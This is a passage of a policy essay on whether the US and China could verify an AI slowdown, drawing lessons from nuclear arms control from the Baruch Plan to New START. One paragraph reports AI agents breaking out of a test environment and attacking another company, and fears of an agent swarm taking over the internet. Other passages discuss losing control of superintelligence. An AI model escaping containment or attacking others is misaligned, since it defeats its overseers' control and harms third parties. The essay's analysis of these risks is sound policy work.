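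American engineers could show in Virginia that a verification device works, but Chinese inspectors would still worry about hidden faults, as Americans would with Chinese equipment. The two governments would eventually have to test devices together. They could start with simple ones in their AI dialogue, before either had accepted any limit.

Another option is to choose a limit that is easier to check. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of data centers they add. Satellites can easily find sites that large, and inspectors would not need to know what each chip was computing. Wenger thinks even such a coarse deal would considerably delay recursive self-improvement, because self-improvement depends on huge additions of computing power.

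Hawks might like a cap that kept America's advantage in chips. China would probably dislike it for the same reason, and might ask to build more than the United States until the gap narrowed. The cap would also do little to limit progress from better algorithms. But it would need far less verification than a complete halt, so Washington could not reject it merely because inspection methods were immature.

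### Whether a race defeats itself

Much of this reasoning assumes that winning would be good for the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply the opposite. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They describe three dangers that the leading country would have to overcome.

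If superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. America could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to keep the work secret, but the data centers are probably too large to hide. Or China could hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to be careful. America would also have to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research to keep its lead, which would give China more reason to use force.

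The United States could also lose control of the system it had built. A system able to defeat another great power's armed forces would threaten its owner too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires progress too fast for rivals to match, which would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. They don't say how likely a loss of control is.

Even if Americans kept control of the AI, only a few of them would have that control. A company, project leader or security agency would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the country had gained over China. Winning a race meant to protect democracy could therefore end democracy in the United States.

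Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Their example game, read to match their explanation, gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

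With these scores, even very imperfect verification could be enough. If a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* points on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. But this result depends on a country getting only 2 points when it races and its rival holds back. If it got 9 points, each country would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If it got more than 10, no assurance would be enough.

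Another of their examples shows how a government that cares only about survival could still choose to race. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if America doesn't. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5, the same government would wait.

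### Testing the premises

James Fearon doubts that a nuclear power could be disarmed, which counts against the premise that superintelligence would be decisive. If he is right, a race is less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suppose, but also less necessary. Their argument would then not count against ordinary competition, and they say that keeping a general technological lead over China need not mean racing to superintelligence.

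Parrack's figures suggest that a decisive advantage might not require a sudden leap. A country with nine times its rival's compute could extend its lead steadily and have more time to study its systems. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because the rival would expect to lose and would steal the technology or attack. With that reply, their argument depends more on the risk of war and less on the risk of losing control of AI.

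Many hawks also want more than survival. Aschenbrenner wants the free world to prevail, and Amodei wants democracies strong enough to contain autocracies. Someone with these aims would give a lone American victory more than 2 points, and perhaps more than a mutual halt, which could make the situation a prisoner's dilemma for them after all. The argument is strongest against hawks who say they are racing only to avoid defeat.

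Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections looks less justified in 2026 than it did in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the companies closest to superintelligence now sell their models to millions of customers, often from data centers similar to those such a project would use. Katzke and Futerman did warn that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make control harder.

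Events have strengthened the case that the danger is shared. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. China would suffer from that as much as America, whichever country had built the agents. Beall writes that Bessent named "weaponization and runaway AI" as the two risks that needed Trump's and Xi's attention. If both leaders come to fear runaway AI more than losing the race, winning alone will be worth less to each of them, and they will need less evidence to trust a deal.

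### Going first

Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This reverses the order hawks usually demand, in which China acts first.

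With a six-month lead, the United States could try this briefly and still be ahead. A month's pause would shorten the lead by at most about a month, and perhaps less. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese laboratories' own progress from what they take from America through smuggled chips, distillation and spying. If much of their progress comes from copying, it would slow when American companies stopped producing better models to copy.

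Milder measures would reduce the lead even less. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks while continuing its other research, and he thinks this postponed dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

Theft, which Aschenbrenner also warned about, could end America's lead during a pause. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that small security companies have broken into American laboratories within hours. But theft would also wipe out a lead that America had gained by racing. Harjas concludes that the laboratories should not push the frontier until they can keep such hackers out, which is an argument for using a pause to improve security.

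A first pause would test China's intentions only if Beijing knew how to respond. Washington could ask it to stop one named training run and admit inspectors to one large data center within 30 days. Without such a request, Chinese officials could easily mistake the pause for an ordinary delay, and American hawks could read their silence as a refusal.

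## What nuclear arms control shows about demands for verification

People on both sides of the AI debate cite the history of nuclear arms control. Senator Banks says that America's adversaries often violated nuclear agreements, while Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. For decades, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would accept limits on nuclear weapons only with strict verification. The Soviets sometimes moved toward meeting that demand, and declassified documents now show how the US government responded.

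### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. An American committee had already concluded that inspection and policing alone could not protect against atomic war, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also insisted that no great power be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

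Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Baruch said the system had to be "adequate" and "fully effective", but did not say who would decide when it met that standard. He wanted the authority's charter to set out the stages, and he gave no dates. The Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and surveyors while the Americans still had their bombs. Moscow wanted the weapons banned first.

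The Soviet position on inspection shifted in late 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's files. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country appeared to oppose all verification. The next month, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But Molotov wanted those bodies to belong to the Security Council system, and the dispute over the veto remained. The commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

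Better terms would probably not have produced an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the program, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up the American bombs either. Holloway thinks Stalin's attention to the talks does not show that he wanted an agreement.

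Baruch's offer was more generous than Aschenbrenner's because the United States would eventually have given up its own weapons, but Moscow still refused it. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin still expected to catch up, and he did in 1949, while the United States would make its AI offer only once China no longer hoped to. The Baruch Plan is therefore stronger evidence against offering one-sided terms early than against offering them late.

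### Twenty inspections or three

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests and began negotiating a permanent ban. An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, but an underground one can look like a small earthquake. That summer, scientists from East and West agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor.

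Within months the United States raised its demand. In January 1959 it announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes than expected would look like tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the Soviets would see this as "a breach of faith". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake. A classified overestimate of how easily China could hide a training run might do similar damage to an AI agreement.

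After that the American figure fell steadily, while the Soviet one went down to zero and back.

| Date | Yearly inspections the US wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviets would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, and privately 5 | 2 or 3 |

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* gives the public American demand as seven on-site inspections. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. American demands had fallen partly because a research project called Vela found better ways to detect tests and fewer tremors that could be mistaken for them.

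A rough calculation shows what the two sides were arguing about. American officials arrived at 20 inspections by taking a fifth of the unidentified tremors they expected each year, which implies about 100 tremors. Suppose that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognized a test. If the Soviets secretly tested five times in a year, 20 inspections would have a 67 percent chance of exposing at least one test. Five inspections would have a 23 percent chance and three a 14 percent chance. The Americans had already given up far more protection than the last two inspections would have provided. (The real chances would have been higher, since intelligence could tell inspectors where to look.)

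The Soviets also objected to what inspectors might see. Premier Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying, and he wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, promised not to use inspections to gather other information and offered precautions for the inspectors' journeys. But Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. China might likewise fear that inspectors counting its chips would reveal shortages that Washington could worsen with export controls.

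Americans disagreed about how certain they needed to be of catching violations. Eisenhower thought that a reasonable chance of catching a violator would deter cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later judged that the country would run a greater risk without the treaty than with it. Banks's test for AI does not compare the risk of an agreement with the risk of having none.

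In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators instead took ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each country could monitor with its own instruments. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had won assurances about further testing and better monitoring.

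The United States therefore got a treaty by dropping its demand for inspectors and accepting that underground testing would stay legal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. Albert Wenger's proposed cap on new data centers involves a similar trade.

### A demand that Moscow accepted

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option". The Soviet Union would destroy all its intermediate-range missiles, including the new SS-20s aimed at Europe and Asia, and the United States would cancel the missiles it planned to put in Europe. The United States had no comparable missiles in place, so it was asking Moscow to trade existing weapons for planned ones. Critics thought the administration had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, connects the offer with pressure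 from the peace movement. The administration could have intended both to respond to that pressure and to have Moscow refuse.

The Soviets did refuse, and they walked out of the talks when American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. They came back in March 1985. In July 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, which was more than Reagan had first asked for.

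The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) attributes this mainly to American persistence and the unity of the NATO allies. Hawks have a fair point here, because the missiles the United States deployed gave Moscow a reason to bargain. But Gorbachev also had his own reasons. Brookings (2016) points to the state of the Soviet economy, which made military spending hard to justify. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that the Soviet leadership especially feared the American missiles because they could reach Soviet targets quickly. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him to make a major concession while there was still time to reach a deal with Reagan.

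### American second thoughts

In March 1987, while the Soviets were still resisting a worldwide ban, the United States proposed what was probably the most intrusive inspection system ever put forward in arms talks. Each country could send inspectors to a suspicious site in the other at short notice, and the other could not refuse. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

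To the Americans' surprise, the Soviets accepted the principle. In some respects they asked for more, including the right to inspect private factories and American bases in other countries. Time reported that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were now resisting the American proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors walking around a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall."

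In late August American negotiators reduced their demand, limiting surprise inspections to a few facilities. The administration explained that once both countries had agreed to destroy every missile of this kind, there would be no working factories or launch sites left to check. This explanation was at least partly sincere. According to the arms control agency's history, Americans had told the Soviets in April, before the second thoughts became public, that a complete ban would be simpler to verify. Any missile found under a complete ban would prove a violation, whereas if each side had kept 100 warheads, inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. Resistance from American agencies probably also made the simpler system more welcome.

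The final treaty still required extensive inspection. Each side checked the other's declared missile bases, watched crews destroy the missiles, and kept a permanent team outside a missile factory. Inspectors could also visit former sites at short notice, up to a yearly quota. An American inspection official, quoted by the National Academies Press, emphasized that his teams could not go "anyplace, anytime", but only to the 133 Soviet sites on an agreed list. The Soviets could visit 31 sites in the United States and others in allied countries. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

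Before the Senate voted on the treaty, Halsted, a former arms control official, argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that people were giving inspections too much credit. He doubted that inspectors who found nothing would reassure anyone who already suspected cheating. He thought the treaty would hold mainly because neither side had much reason to cheat. Each kept more than 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons, and a permitted Soviet missile, the SS-25, could hit anything the banned SS-20 could.

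The INF Treaty is a limited precedent for an AI pause. A complete ban makes violations easier to recognize, but Aschenbrenner argues that it also makes them more rewarding. Cheating on the INF Treaty offered less advantage because both countries kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. If a secret project could reach superintelligence, countries that had halted frontier AI would have no similar protection.

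The treaty also stayed in force after its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019.

### Better instruments and no ratification

After the Cold War, governments returned to the complete test ban that Kennedy had failed to get. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favor of the 67 needed and 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own warheads to be sure they still worked.

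By then detection was much better than it had been in Kennedy's time, and it kept improving. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, most of which now operate. They detect tremors, underwater sound and radioactive particles in the air, among other signs. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that instruments could detect tests above one kiloton with "high probability", whereas the experts of 1958 had hoped to detect most tests down to five kilotons. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. The United States still has not ratified the treaty. Neither has China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

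Of all the nuclear cases, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty best supports the suspicion that better verification will not satisfy people who demand it. Its opponents can answer that the treaty bans even tiny explosions, which its monitoring network might miss, and that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Entry into force requires ratification by the United States and China, among others, so the Senate would have to approve the treaty before anyone could use its strongest form of verification.

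However, the argument about American warheads has nothing to do with monitoring, so a senator who believed it would have voted no even if every test were detectable. Michael Kratsios's opposition to global governance of AI is similarly unrelated to monitoring.

### Reciprocal restraint with China

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that future nuclear agreements must include China as well as Russia, allow verification, and be negotiated from a position of strength. Two State Department officials made similar arguments that month. Thomas DiNanno opposed American restraint that others did not match, and Christopher Yeaw said that unless China became more open, American planners had to prepare for the worst.

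China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Liang (2026) notes that Beijing has long used this position to avoid substantive talks, and that the Pentagon sees "no appetite" in China for such talks. China has a little over 600 warheads, and US intelligence agencies think it may have 1,000 ready for use by 2030.

"Reciprocal" could mean several things when the arsenals are so unequal. New START let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 long-range warheads each. If China joined them under that ceiling, it could more than double its arsenal. If all three accepted a ceiling of 600, the United States and Russia would have to remove most of their deployed warheads, while China would give up almost nothing. A freeze would keep the American advantage over China. Anthropic's call for laboratories to stop "under the same conditions" is ambiguous in the same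 way, and the United States also has a lead to protect in AI.

### Why some demands led to treaties

The amount of inspection that Washington demanded does not explain which talks succeeded. The Soviets refused five inspection visits a year in 1963 but accepted a highly intrusive system in 1987. With both treaties that the Senate approved, the two governments preferred the agreement to none, and neither had to disarm while the other kept the banned weapon indefinitely. The treaties also restricted things that the other side could see, or that would have given a cheater little advantage.

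Some American officials recognized that the choice of limit mattered. A note to the CIA's director (CIA 1985) asked why the United States would want limits so sweeping that checking them required on-site inspections, when the other country was hostile and obsessed with secrecy. The note conceded that there were answers. One is that the easiest limits to check may leave the most dangerous activity unrestricted, as the 1963 treaty did.

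It also helped that Reagan's demand was specific. Even if some of his officials hoped that Moscow would refuse to give up its missiles, Gorbachev knew what he had to accept, and the Americans could not easily deny that he had accepted it. If Reagan had asked only for proof of Soviet good faith, Gorbachev would have had nothing definite to agree to. The Americans could still soften their inspection demands, and they did.

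### Where AI is harder

The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, whereas the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev banned had no civilian use. Atomic energy posed a similar problem in 1946. Baruch proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international authority, so that anyone else seen doing it would plainly be breaking the rules. An equivalent for AI would put the largest data centers under international management. American companies would fight this, and Kratsios's objection would fully apply.

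AI development is also easier to conceal than nuclear weapons development. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test, whereas a training run can pass for ordinary computing. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching a crew crush it, but they could not confirm that a laboratory had deleted every copy of a model.

The United States would probably have stronger second thoughts about inspections for AI than it had about inspections for missiles. A Soviet inspector at a missile plant might have learned something about American engineering, but a Chinese inspector at Anthropic or OpenAI might see the algorithms that keep the United States ahead. Equipment that checks a computation without revealing the model would help if both governments trusted it.

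Negotiators also have less time to agree on limits for AI. The test-ban talks took almost five years to produce a partial treaty. At the pace Anthropic reported in June 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can handle would double 15 times in five years, so a definition of a dangerous model could be out of date long before a treaty was signed. The INF talks moved quickly once both leaders wanted a treaty, but the first inspection, in July 1988, still came almost 16 months after the American inspection proposal of March 1987. That is more than twice as long as the present American lead in AI.
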